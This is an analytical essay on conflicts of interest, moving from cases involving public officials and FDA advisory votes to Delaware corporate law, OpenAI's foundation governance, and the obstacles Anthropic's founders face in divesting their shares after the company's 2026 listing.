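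Carney's friendship with Dan Goldberg, the chief executive of the satellite operator Telesat, then caused trouble that neither the trust nor the screen could have prevented. The two have known each other for nearly two decades, and in August 2026 the government awarded Telesat a $2.3 billion contract. Carney says he had no part in the award and had told the commissioner about the friendship. But Walsh (2026) reported in *PM Carney asks ethics watchdog to impose conflict-of-interest screen* that no formal screen covered Telesat until Carney asked for one on 13 November, after the Conservatives had requested an inquiry. He also hasn't clarified whether he stayed out of other discussions about the company.

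### People the government badly wanted

Moncef Slaoui had run vaccine development at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). In May 2020 President Trump put him in charge of Operation Warp Speed, the programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly. He sat on the board of Moderna, which made one of the leading candidates, and owned about $10 million of stock in GSK, which was working on another. Slaoui resigned from the board and agreed to sell $12 million of Moderna stock, but insisted on keeping the GSK shares, according to ProPublica. He called them his retirement. "I cannot take the job if I have to sell them," he said in an interview quoted by Common Dreams (2020).

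The administration instead hired Slaoui as a contractor, and the conflict rules for federal employees don't apply to contractors. KFF Health News called this an end run around the regulations. Contractors are supposed to have less authority than employees, but Slaoui was the top scientific adviser to a $12 billion programme. According to Common Dreams, the health department's inspector general decided in July that he didn't have to disclose or sell his investments. The advocacy group Public Citizen kept challenging his status as a contractor. According to its *Complaint to HHS and OPM Re*, the inspector general's office suggested that other officials might have to settle the question.

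Even the sale Slaoui did make came after he had taken the job. The following Monday, the press reported that he would give up his Moderna options. That same day, the company announced promising early trial results, and the options gained at least $3 million in value, according to MedCity News. An official who sells after being appointed holds both the post and the asset for a time, and in a fast-moving field the asset can gain millions of dollars in value within days.

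Slaoui still held his GSK shares on 31 July, when Warp Speed agreed to pay GSK and its partner Sanofi up to $2.1 billion for their vaccine. There is no public evidence that he favoured GSK. Moderna's vaccine reached Americans that December, while GSK and Sanofi's never did, but that outcome depended mostly on the trials, so it doesn't show whether the decision to pay GSK and Sanofi was disinterested. Slaoui may well have been the best person for the job, but he had acquired his shares in the same career that gave him his vaccine experience.

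David Sacks's case is similar, although he sold much more. He is a partner in the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He and the firm sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). He also sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI. But he stayed at Craft, and he and the firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

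Two waivers covered what remained. The first, in March 2025, let Sacks work on matters of "general applicability" in the crypto industry, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. The White House issued it a month after Trump fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics. The second, in June, dealt with his AI holdings. Sacks then helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, which set policy for the industry in which he and his firm held those 400 investments.

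The dispute is about whether the remaining interests were small enough to waive. Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous, objective analysis. Supporters of the arrangement can reply that Sacks gave up more than most appointees own, and that a waiver for general policy still leaves him barred from working on matters such as a contract with a company he partly owns. Both sides can be right, because a venture investor with hundreds of small stakes has little to gain from any one company's contract and much more from a policy that benefits the whole industry. The waivers allowed Sacks to work on such policies.

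Craft's companies could also benefit without any decision by Sacks. When the AI start-up Vultron announced that it had raised $22 million, it advertised the investment from a firm co-founded by the "White House AI adviser", according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. Recusal doesn't prevent that kind of advantage, because there is no decision for the official to step aside from.

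The terms of Sacks's job, like Slaoui's, accommodated his refusal to sell. Sacks didn't want to divest from Craft or take a full-time post that needed Senate confirmation, according to press reports cited in a senators' letter that the Senate Banking Committee published. He served instead as a special government employee. In September 2025, the Office of Senator Warren (2025) opened an inquiry into whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit.

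### Counting the votes again

Cases like these don't show whether the official would have decided differently without the conflict. Researchers can get closer to an answer at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether a drug is safe and effective. Many of the experts have financial ties to drug companies. The FDA publishes the meeting transcripts, so anyone can recount the votes without the conflicted members.

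Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant declared a conflict at 73% of them, but only 1% of committee members were recused. At 76 of the meetings, there was a yes-or-no vote on a specific drug that was suitable for recounting without the members who had any conflict. Excluding those members would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and no different at 4. The typical shift at the 31 meetings was three votes. The overall result would not have changed at any meeting.

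Supporters of the FDA took this as proof that its conflict rules were working, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. It also reported that none of the 221 results would have changed, but the recount covered only the 76.

Some of the 31 shifts in margin probably reflect arithmetic rather than bias. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three of the twelve have conflicts, removing those three leaves 9 to 0, so the margin falls by three even if nobody was biased. Lurie and colleagues included unanimous votes in this calculation, and many of those votes favoured the drug.

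Their comparison of members within the same meeting avoids this problem because it leaves out unanimous votes. Members with any conflict were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one. If 60 in 100 unconflicted members would vote yes, about 66 in 100 conflicted members would. Members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were 20% more likely to vote for it, which is odd because a competitor would usually prefer the drug to fail. Lurie and colleagues suggest that members with any industry tie may be friendlier to industry. They found no clear effect for ties to the drug's own maker, but they had only 11 meetings to compare, too few to rule out a substantial bias in either direction.

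A 10% bias seldom matters in a lopsided vote, but it can decide a close one. In 2005 a committee considered whether three COX-2 inhibitor painkillers should stay on the market despite evidence of heart risks. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. This is a single case from outside the study's period, so it doesn't overturn the wider result, but it does show that the finding of no changed outcomes in those 76 votes may not hold for future ones.

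The recount also doesn't test full recusal, because it removes a member's vote but not any influence that member had on the others by speaking beforehand. It doesn't measure the effect of very large interests either, because the FDA had already excluded anyone with more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their wealth, invested in an affected company.

The study by Lurie and colleagues does offer some evidence on whether experts without conflicts are scarce. Across the 16 committees, the share of voting participants' appearances that involved a conflict ranged from 10% to 51%, and seven committees kept it to 20% or less. Lurie and colleagues infer that with enough effort the FDA could assemble committees largely free of conflicts. But there are many drug experts, and it would be harder to find someone who had run vaccine development at a major company and owned no stock in one.

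*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members over 15 years. Members whose only financial ties were to the drug's maker tended to vote in its favour, while members with ties to several companies did not, according to a summary by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. This gives some support to the idea behind diversified funds and trusts, that an interest spread over many companies sways a decision less than a stake in one. But it is a correlation, which could also arise if companies hire consultants who already like their products.

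Blind trusts and forced sales have much less evidence behind them. Few studies measure whether they change the decisions of legislators or officials. Research on politicians' shareholdings mostly examines whether they beat the market or vote to benefit companies whose shares they own, which can show that a problem may exist but doesn't test the remedies. American blind trusts are so rare, and their contents so secret, that a researcher would struggle to assemble a sample. Officials who choose them may also be more careful than those who don't.

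The Canadian committee therefore had to rely largely on opinion and experience. Ontario's integrity commissioner, Cathryn Motherwell, oversees trusts for eight provincial ministers, none of whom also has a screen. She told the committee that she would want proof that trusts fail before forcing anyone to sell, and had seen none. Her counterpart in Quebec said much the same. But a conflict of interest usually leaves no trace in the decision it affects, so the lack of known failures is only mildly reassuring. Other witnesses warned that forced sales would deter able people from office. Slaoui's refusal somewhat supports that worry, although he may have been bargaining.

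### Which remedy fails under which condition

Four conditions account for most of the trouble in the six cases:

| Condition | What gives way | Where it happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner knows what is in the trust, and the trustee may not sell it | The blind trust | Johnson's stations; Carney's Brookfield interests |
| An emergency leaves no time to find a substitute | Recusal | Paulson in September 2008 |
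| The government wants a particular expert | The demand to sell | Slaoui; Sacks |
| A former employer still gains from the official's decisions | The sale, which ends the financial interest but not the loyalty | Wilson; Paulson |

These conditions can occur together. Paulson faced an emergency that his old firm, Goldman, stood to gain from, and his experience of Wall Street was one reason he had the job. His sale of $500 million in stock remained effective, but his promise to avoid Goldman was the only other protection against favouritism, and it lapsed within days of the crisis.

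The strength of a remedy also depended on who could refuse the appointment. Wilson sold his holdings because he needed the votes of senators who weren't especially inclined to accommodate him. Slaoui and Sacks took posts that required no Senate vote, so they negotiated with an administration that wanted to hire them. Johnson and Carney already held the highest office, and nobody could require them to sell as a condition of taking it.

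## What conflict rules already bind AI company leaders?

The rules in those six cases came with public office. The directors and executives of an AI company are bound mainly by the corporate law of the state that chartered it, which is Delaware for Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company. Delaware's courts enforce detailed conflict rules, but those rules exist to protect a company's shareholders from its insiders, so they mostly don't cover a decision that enriches the company at other people's expense.

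### The duty of loyalty and section 144

Directors and executives of Delaware companies owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before making decisions. They also owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own. A director breaches the duty of loyalty by selling the company land at an inflated price, for example, or by taking a business opportunity that belonged to the company.

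Judges rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors with no personal stake, even if it turns out badly. Directors who have a stake may face a much harder test, called "entire fairness", which requires them to prove that both the price and the process were fair to the company.

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) rewrote section 144 of the state's corporation law to define who counts as a disinterested director. Such a director is not a party to the deal, has no "material interest" in it and has no "material relationship" with anyone who does. A relationship can involve family, money or work, and is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's judgment.

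Suppose the chief executive of an AI company privately owns a data centre and wants the company to lease it for $500 million. Section 144 protects the lease from a shareholder's lawsuit if it meets any one of three conditions:

- The disinterested directors know the material facts, and a majority of them approve the lease in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors has to approve or recommend it.
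- The shareholders know the material facts, and the lease wins a majority of the votes cast by those with no stake in it.
- The lease is fair to the company and its shareholders.

The rules are slightly different if the person on the other side of a deal controls the company. A controlling shareholder has a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the board, or equivalent power through at least a third of the votes combined with managerial authority. Under earlier case law, a controller needed both an independent committee and a vote of the other shareholders to avoid a full fairness review. Now either one is enough, except when the controller is buying out everyone else.

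If the board of a listed company has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence standards, a court will presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which they are not a party. A shareholder can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) points out that the presumption holds even if the person with an interest in the deal put the director on the board.

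The first court to interpret the new section 144 set a high bar for showing that directors lack independence. Bouchard, Darby and colleagues describe the case, *Ayers v. Foley*, in *Delaware’s First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*. A shareholder challenged a stock award to the chairman and founder of Fidelity National Financial. Some directors had served with the chairman on other boards and invested alongside him in sports teams, but the judge held that these ties were not enough to show that a majority of the board lacked independence from him. The judge let the claim over the directors' own pay proceed against those who had approved it, because people who set their own pay always have a personal interest in the decision.

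A second case, *Rutledge v. Clearway*, tested whether the amendment was constitutional. It concerned an April 2024 asset purchase between Clearway Energy and its majority shareholder. A committee of independent directors had approved the deal without a vote by the other shareholders, and a shareholder challenged its fairness (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025). According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the state's Supreme Court upheld the amendment on 27 February 2026, finding that it did not unlawfully take away the lower court's power to grant a remedy or unlawfully cancel existing claims.

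Delaware has its own conflict of interest when it writes these rules, because it earns fees from the companies they govern. That gave the legislature a commercial reason to loosen them. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reported that many observers saw the amendment as an attempt to keep companies that were thinking of leaving the state after unwelcome court decisions.

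### Musk on both sides of a deal

Elon Musk has often been on both sides of a transaction, the situation these rules are meant for. In 2016 Tesla, then a Delaware corporation, bought the solar-panel company SolarCity for more than $2 billion in shares. Musk ran Tesla, chaired SolarCity and owned more than a fifth of each. Tesla shareholders sued, and in 2022 Delaware's Court of Chancery reviewed the deal for entire fairness. It found that Musk had been more involved in the process than someone with his conflict should have been, but that Tesla had paid a fair price. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in 2023.

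Musk would probably win the same case more easily now. Under section 144, a shareholder without a majority or the right to choose most of the board must now hold at least a third to count as controlling. Musk owned about 22% of Tesla, so he would count as an ordinary interested director, and approval by Tesla's disinterested directors could protect the deal.

Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 while running Tesla, which was developing AI for its cars and robots. Tesla shareholders sued him in Delaware in 2024, alleging that he had diverted talent and scarce AI chips to xAI. The duty of loyalty covers this claim because it accuses Musk of taking a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla. xAI bought Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026.

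Deals between two companies that share a major owner need an independent check because the owner can profit when the buyer overpays. Suppose someone owns 40% of the buyer and 50% of the seller, and the buyer overpays by $10 billion in cash. The owner loses $4 billion through the buyer and gains $5 billion through the seller, for a profit of $1 billion, while the buyer's other shareholders lose $6 billion. A sensible remedy is to require approval from an independent committee or from those other shareholders, who have a reason to resist the owner because their own money is at stake.

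Delaware law didn't govern the two later deals, because X and xAI were Nevada companies and SpaceX had moved its legal home to Texas. Both states have their own, broadly similar rules for deals in which a director has a personal interest.

### When everyone's shares go up

Section 144's definition of a material interest excludes any benefit that "would devolve on the corporation or the stockholders generally". A chief executive who leases a building to the company therefore has a conflict, but one who makes a billion dollars because all the shares rise does not. This makes sense in an ordinary dispute, because the other shareholders want the chief executive to care about the share price and often pay executives in stock for that reason.

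The invented AI company worth $800 billion shows the difficulty. Suppose its engineers have finished a model whose release would add $40 billion to the company's value. The safety staff think there is a 2% chance that the model helps someone cause a disaster costing other people $4 trillion. In that case, the company would pay out everything it has and go bankrupt. The shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so the release looks like this:

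| | No disaster (98%) | Disaster (2%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders | Gain $40 billion | Lose $800 billion | Gain $23 billion |
| Everyone else | No loss | Lose $3,160 billion after compensation | Lose $63 billion |

The founder with 3% of the shares gains about $700 million on average from the release, but has no material interest in it under section 144 because every other shareholder gains in proportion. All seven of the company's decision-makers could therefore vote, and a committee of disinterested directors could include large shareholders. A shareholder vote would not remove the conflict either, since the shareholders benefit from the release.

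Other laws still apply. People harmed by the model could sue the company, and directors have to set up and monitor a system that warns them of serious risks to its main business. But directors owe that duty to the company, so it protects outsiders only when their losses would also become the company's. Directors also may not knowingly break the law. If the seven attacked every rival's computers, a shareholder could sue them because the attack was illegal, but the chief executive's $48 billion gain would not be a separate ground for complaint.

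Directors of an ordinary Delaware company might even have trouble justifying restraint. They may consider outsiders' interests only to the extent that this helps shareholders financially, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). In practice this limit is loose, because a board can usually argue that a disaster would hurt the company too. In the example, however, the average shareholder still gains after accounting for the risk of bankruptcy.

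### Section 365(c) and the public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors have wider duties. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to go public, gives the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors therefore have to consider the $63 billion loss to everyone else.

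Under section 365(c), a director's ownership of the company's stock "shall not alone" create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, even if the shareholding is large and one of the three interests is therefore also the director's own. The exception is a shareholding that would create a conflict at an ordinary company. For example, a director might hold a special class of shares that gets paid first in a sale, and so favour a sale that leaves the other shareholders with nothing.

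The clause dates from the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020), and the main argument for it is practical. Directors get strong legal protection for balancing decisions only if they are disinterested, and the original statute didn't make clear whether a director who owned shares qualified, as Freshfields' *New DGCL amendments and market developments continue to shift balance* explains. Many companies pay directors in shares, and founders usually own many. If owning shares alone disqualified a director, a founder-led benefit corporation could face a lawsuit over nearly every important decision, including decisions to give up profit for safety. Some founders would probably have chosen an ordinary corporation instead, where their duty to outsiders is even weaker.

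Benefit corporations became much more common after the 2020 changes, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Elimination of Statutory Barriers* (2021). It is hard to say how much section 365(c) contributed, because the same bill also made conversion easier by lowering the required shareholder vote from two-thirds to a simple majority.

The argument against the clause is that it copies a rule from ordinary companies, but the reason for that rule doesn't cover the duty to the public. Owning shares gives directors an incentive to fulfil their duty to make money for shareholders. It gives them no similar incentive to serve the public, and in the example above it gives them an incentive not to. The clause also has no upper limit. It treats a professor with $2 million in shares the same as a founder with $24 billion, whereas a federal official generally loses the basic exemption above $15,000.

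The clause matters more because the rest of the statute protects directors so strongly. Yosifon (2025), in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, generally objects to these protections, although not to share ownership itself. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the outsiders whose interests they are supposed to weigh, so those people cannot sue. Only shareholders can, and they must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. Without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance the three interests doesn't normally count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court decides whether directors are personally liable. Yosifon thinks this freedom could make benefit corporations bolder than ordinary ones. His example is an AI company, formed partly to help the environment, whose board accepts terrible local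 damage from power generation because it expects AI to make up for it later.

The first court ruling on these duties came in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a private company that raised money from two existing investors, one of which had chosen two of the company's directors. The deal would raise the investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the independent committee that had negotiated the deal. The court dismissed the case, applying the statute's protection for decisions that are informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The judge took the last condition to mean only that the decision must not waste the company's assets.

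Few boards will fail that test. It protects an AI company that delays a profitable model for the public's sake as much as one that rushes the model out. Section 365(c) lets directors with billions of dollars in shares count as disinterested, so the founder's $700 million would not by itself bring closer scrutiny of a decision to rush.

### Disclosure and the controlled company

Item 404 of Regulation S-K, a federal securities rule, also requires a listed company to report any transaction above $120,000 between itself and a director, executive, large shareholder or close relative of one of these people, if that person has a material interest in it. The report names the person and describes the interest and the sum involved. It would reveal the chief executive's data centre lease, which other shareholders could then investigate. But the rule exempts a benefit that a person receives only as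 a shareholder and in the same proportion as everyone else with that class of shares, so the company doesn't have to report a founder's gain from releasing a model. OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so it doesn't have to file these reports.

Nasdaq, where Anthropic has applied to list its shares, normally requires most of a company's directors to be independent. An independent director can't be an executive or employee of the company, or have any other relationship that would interfere with their judgment. Under Nasdaq's guidance, owning shares doesn't by itself prevent a director from being independent.

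A "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, may skip some of these requirements. Anthropic says in its filing that it qualifies because a company owned by its co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. It therefore doesn't need a majority of independent directors, and it doesn't have to leave executive pay and the choice of board candidates to independent directors. The usual justification is that a controlling owner can already protect its own investment. A controlled company still needs an independent audit committee and an independent body to review its related-party deals.

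The exemption may make little difference to Anthropic's board, since the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The filing describes the trust's trustees as financially disinterested, which is a stricter standard than Nasdaq sets for directors. That standard doesn't apply to the directors they elect, who can own shares.

### The charity that controls OpenAI

A charity has no shareholders, so its directors cannot claim that a rising share price aligns them with its owners. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's operating company, is the main example among AI companies. Its directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement reached with OpenAI before it restructured. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI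 that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. A foundation director who owned shares in the operating company would have a private interest that could conflict with those duties. State attorneys general can sue a charity's directors, which makes up for the lack of shareholders who could.

Federal tax law also penalises self-dealing, and how strictly depends on the type of charity. Suppose a director leases an office to a public charity for $10 million when a fair rent would be $6 million. The director has to return the extra $4 million and pay a 25% tax on it, or $1 million. If the director doesn't correct the deal in time, they owe a further tax of 200% of the excess, or $8 million. The rules are stricter for a private foundation, which usually depends on a few donors or its own investments. They forbid the lease even at $6 million and allow it only if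 the director charges no rent. A Delaware company's disinterested directors, by contrast, could approve the lease at $6 million.

These taxes apply to dealings with the charity itself. If OpenAI's operating company releases a profitable model, a foundation director who owns shares in the company gets richer without taking anything from the foundation, whose own stake also rises in value. The tax on self-dealing probably doesn't apply to that gain, though the director still owes the foundation a duty of loyalty.

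The agreement with California records a much stronger rule on safety than section 365's balancing test. Under the operating company's charter, the board must consider only the mission when it deals with safety and security, and may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". But this rule governs the reasons directors may act on. It doesn't require them to sell their shares or step aside, and outsiders cannot inspect their motives, as with any conflict of interest.

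Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) argues that people appointed to protect a company's mission can badly hurt investors without making anyone safer. It says OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board almost wiped out the investors and may have made the company less safe. It fairly warns that directors without a financial interest can also judge badly, but it doesn't show that having one would improve their judgment.

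The foundation's stricter duties as a charity also depend on people who serve two organisations, because nearly all of its directors sit on the operating company's board too. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets a condition that at least one more director serve only on that board within a year.

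OpenAI had not named that second director after ten months, according to a September 2026 review by the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. A customer may want a powerful new model quickly, but it may also want one that won't break into its systems. Under the agreement, independent directors should have no interest that could compromise their judgment, but the operating company's board decides which of its own members meet that standard.

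## Can AI leaders divest?

Delaware law lets the leaders of an AI company keep their shares or sell them. An executive who wanted to end their conflict could get rid of the whole holding, as many cabinet nominees do. How hard that is depends largely on who can buy the shares. OpenAI's shares are still private, while Anthropic's have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026.

### Finding a buyer for private shares

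An owner of private shares usually needs the company's approval to sell them, and the company often has the right to buy the shares itself at the price an outsider has offered. Securities law also restricts most such sales to institutions and wealthy individuals, who may have no published accounts to judge the price by. Staff therefore tend to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy up to a fixed amount of stock at a fixed price.

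Even a large tender offer is small next to a founder's stake. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a tender offer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that his holdings are worth nearly $30 billion, according to Fortune (2026). To sell them all, he would need more than four tender offers of that size, with nobody else taking part.

### Selling after a listing

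A stock market listing gives insiders buyers for their shares, but they usually have to wait to sell. They normally sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period, so that heavy selling doesn't push the price down. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic worked on a plan to let some shareholders sell in the offering while it considered longer lock-ups than usual. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that directors, officers and staff other than the founders were free to sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading.

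Anthropic's seven co-founders have to wait longest to sell their stock. Their lock-up lasts up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, although it could end sooner, after the company reports its results for the third quarter of 2027. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that they may be able to sell a portion after about 180 days, in mid-May 2027. Staff are already debating whether to release the company's strongest models, so the founders could face several important decisions before they can sell most of their stock.

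After the lock-up, insider-trading law becomes the main obstacle, because a chief executive nearly always knows something important that investors don't. The usual solution is a pre-arranged trading plan under the federal securities rule 10b5-1. The executive sets the amounts, dates and prices of future sales, or a formula for them, while they have no inside information. A director or officer must then wait 90 to 120 days before the first sale, and a broker carries out the plan even if the executive has since learned inside information.

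A second rule limits how fast insiders can sell on the open market. In any three months, each can normally sell up to 1% of the class of shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater. For Anthropic, 1% is about 77 million shares. At that rate, a founder with 240 million shares would need three quarters to sell 80% of them. Heavy trading would raise the limit, but the seven founders could not all sell quickly without moving the price. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), 1.5 times as many as investors bought in the record-breaking offering.

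These delays make divestment useless as an emergency measure. The chief executive in the invented case has five days to decide and knows that an unreleased system could triple the company's value. Trading on that knowledge would probably be illegal, and $24 billion of stock is too much to sell in a week. The executive would have to sell months before the decision, when they may not yet know that they will face one. Even a sales plan already under way leaves a conflict until the last sale, because an executive who is selling over six months has a reason to delay bad news until the sales are finished.

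### The tax on selling

A founder who sold 192 million shares, 80% of a holding of 240 million, at Anthropic's offer price of $83 would raise $15.9 billion. Founders typically pay almost nothing for their shares, so nearly all of this would be taxable gain. The founder would owe about $3.8 billion in federal tax at the top rate of 23.8%. A California resident could owe another $2.1 billion in state tax, which is charged on gains at up to 13.3%.

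A federal official ordered to sell could defer the federal part of the tax with a certificate of divestiture. A company executive can't get one, but Congress could change that. At a 5% return, four years' deferral would be worth roughly $800 million to this founder. That would be a lot of public money to spend on billionaires, but the change might be worth considering if the founder had to sell everything by a fixed date and the decisions at stake affected everyone.

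Giving the shares to charity avoids the problem, because neither the donor nor the charity normally owes capital gains tax on donated stock. The donor can also usually deduct some of the gift from their taxable income. The tax system therefore favours founders who divest by giving their shares away over those who sell.

### What the 80% pledge would change

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Their stakes are nearly identical, at about 240 million shares each, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026). The table compares what one founder would have at risk under three choices, assuming that the founder has no other wealth and pays both taxes on any sale:

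| Choice | Anthropic shares left | Value at $83 | Loss if the price halves | Loss as a share of total wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything | 240 million | $19.9 billion | $10.0 billion | 50% |
| Give away 80% | 48 million | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion | 50% |
| Sell 80% and put the proceeds in a diversified fund | 48 million | $4.0 billion, plus $10.0 billion in the fund | $2.0 billion | 14% |

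The gift greatly reduces the conflict by cutting the sum at risk by four-fifths. But the founder's remaining wealth is still all Anthropic stock, so if the price halved, they would lose half of what they have. A founder who sold the same shares and diversified would have a much smaller share of their wealth at risk. The remaining $4 billion is also more than 250,000 times the basic $15,000 limit for federal officials.

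The founders have only pledged to give, so they haven't divested anything yet. Canelakes reported that the pledges aren't legally binding and that the filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. A nominee's ethics agreement, by contrast, usually allows three months to sell. Even if the pledges are sincere, rules based on ownership would treat each founder as having a $19.9 billion interest.

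The sum also changes quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two sessions later, a paper loss of $5.7 billion for each founder. Fortune reported that by 4 December the price was about 45% above the offer price, which put each stake near $29 billion. A founder could keep a promise to give away 80% and still have more money than they expected to have before making it.

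### Giving shares to a charity one steers

The founders could give to independent charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds, according to Sataua. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The choice matters because a donor can give up the money and still care a great deal about the share price.

Suppose a founder gives 192 million shares to a foundation and chairs its board. If the share price then halves, the founder loses $2 billion and the foundation loses $8 billion, which together equal the $10 billion the founder would have lost without the gift. If the founder were a federal official, the conflict-of-interest statute would count the foundation's financial interest as the founder's own. The statute might not cover someone who only advises a donor-advised fund, although their motive to protect the share price could be just as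 strong.

A charitable motive could bias a founder's estimate of a model's risk just as personal wealth could. A second $10 billion buys a person very little that the first didn't, but a charity can often use it to help as many people as it did with the first. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, the foundation's $8 billion loss would mean 1.6 million fewer lives saved. A conscientious founder might care more about that loss than about any damage to their own fortune.

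Anthropic's charitable arm is similarly tied to the share price. The company gave 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its stock, to a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. Canelakes reported that its board may add another 2% of the company each time the value rises 50% above a set baseline. Anyone who cares about the fund's causes therefore has a reason to want the company to grow.

The remedy is for the recipient to sell the donated shares. Once a foundation has sold its Anthropic shares and bought a broad index fund, a fall in Anthropic's price barely affects it, and the founder can chair the board without a serious conflict. A pledge meant to resolve a conflict would therefore set a date for the gift and require the charity to sell soon afterwards. Otherwise, shares held in a donor-advised fund could stay there for years, since such funds have no annual payout requirement.

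### Keeping control without the shares

Shareholders who sell or give away stock normally lose the votes that come with it. Anthropic has separated voting power from financial stakes with a single "Class F" share, which gives a company jointly owned by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The share has no economic rights, so it pays nothing when Anthropic does well. Issuing new stock can't dilute it, as Lichtenberg explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share expires once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

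A founder keeps a say in the controlling Class F vote as long as they retain 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. For a founder who held 240 million shares at the listing, that is 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the offer price. A founder could therefore give away 98% of their stock without losing any influence over the vote. But the rule penalises complete divestment, since a founder who gave away the last 2% would lose their say. Anthropic could remove this penalty by dropping the minimum.

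A leader who donates shares can also keep the right to vote them. Two irrevocable proxies give Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the votes of two charities that own Anthropic stock, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The charities still get the money from their shares.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust limits the founders' control because it elects a majority of the board, and the Class F share elects only the other directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) still expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and points out that they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Other employees will receive their own class of stock, with votes on limited matters.

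Divesting reduces a leader's conflict of interest even if they keep control of the company, and the company keeps their knowledge. A founder with $400 million in stock has much less to gain from a reckless release than one with $20 billion. But power can also bias judgment. Someone who believes they should be the person guiding AI may find it hard to conclude that nobody should build it, even after giving away their shares.

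### Trustees who may not own stock

Anthropic's trustees come closer to full divestment than its founders do. They are not allowed to hold the company's stock directly. Anthropic says they own no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. The trust's special share has no economic rights either. A trustee's pay therefore shouldn't depend on how a decision about a risky model affects the share price.

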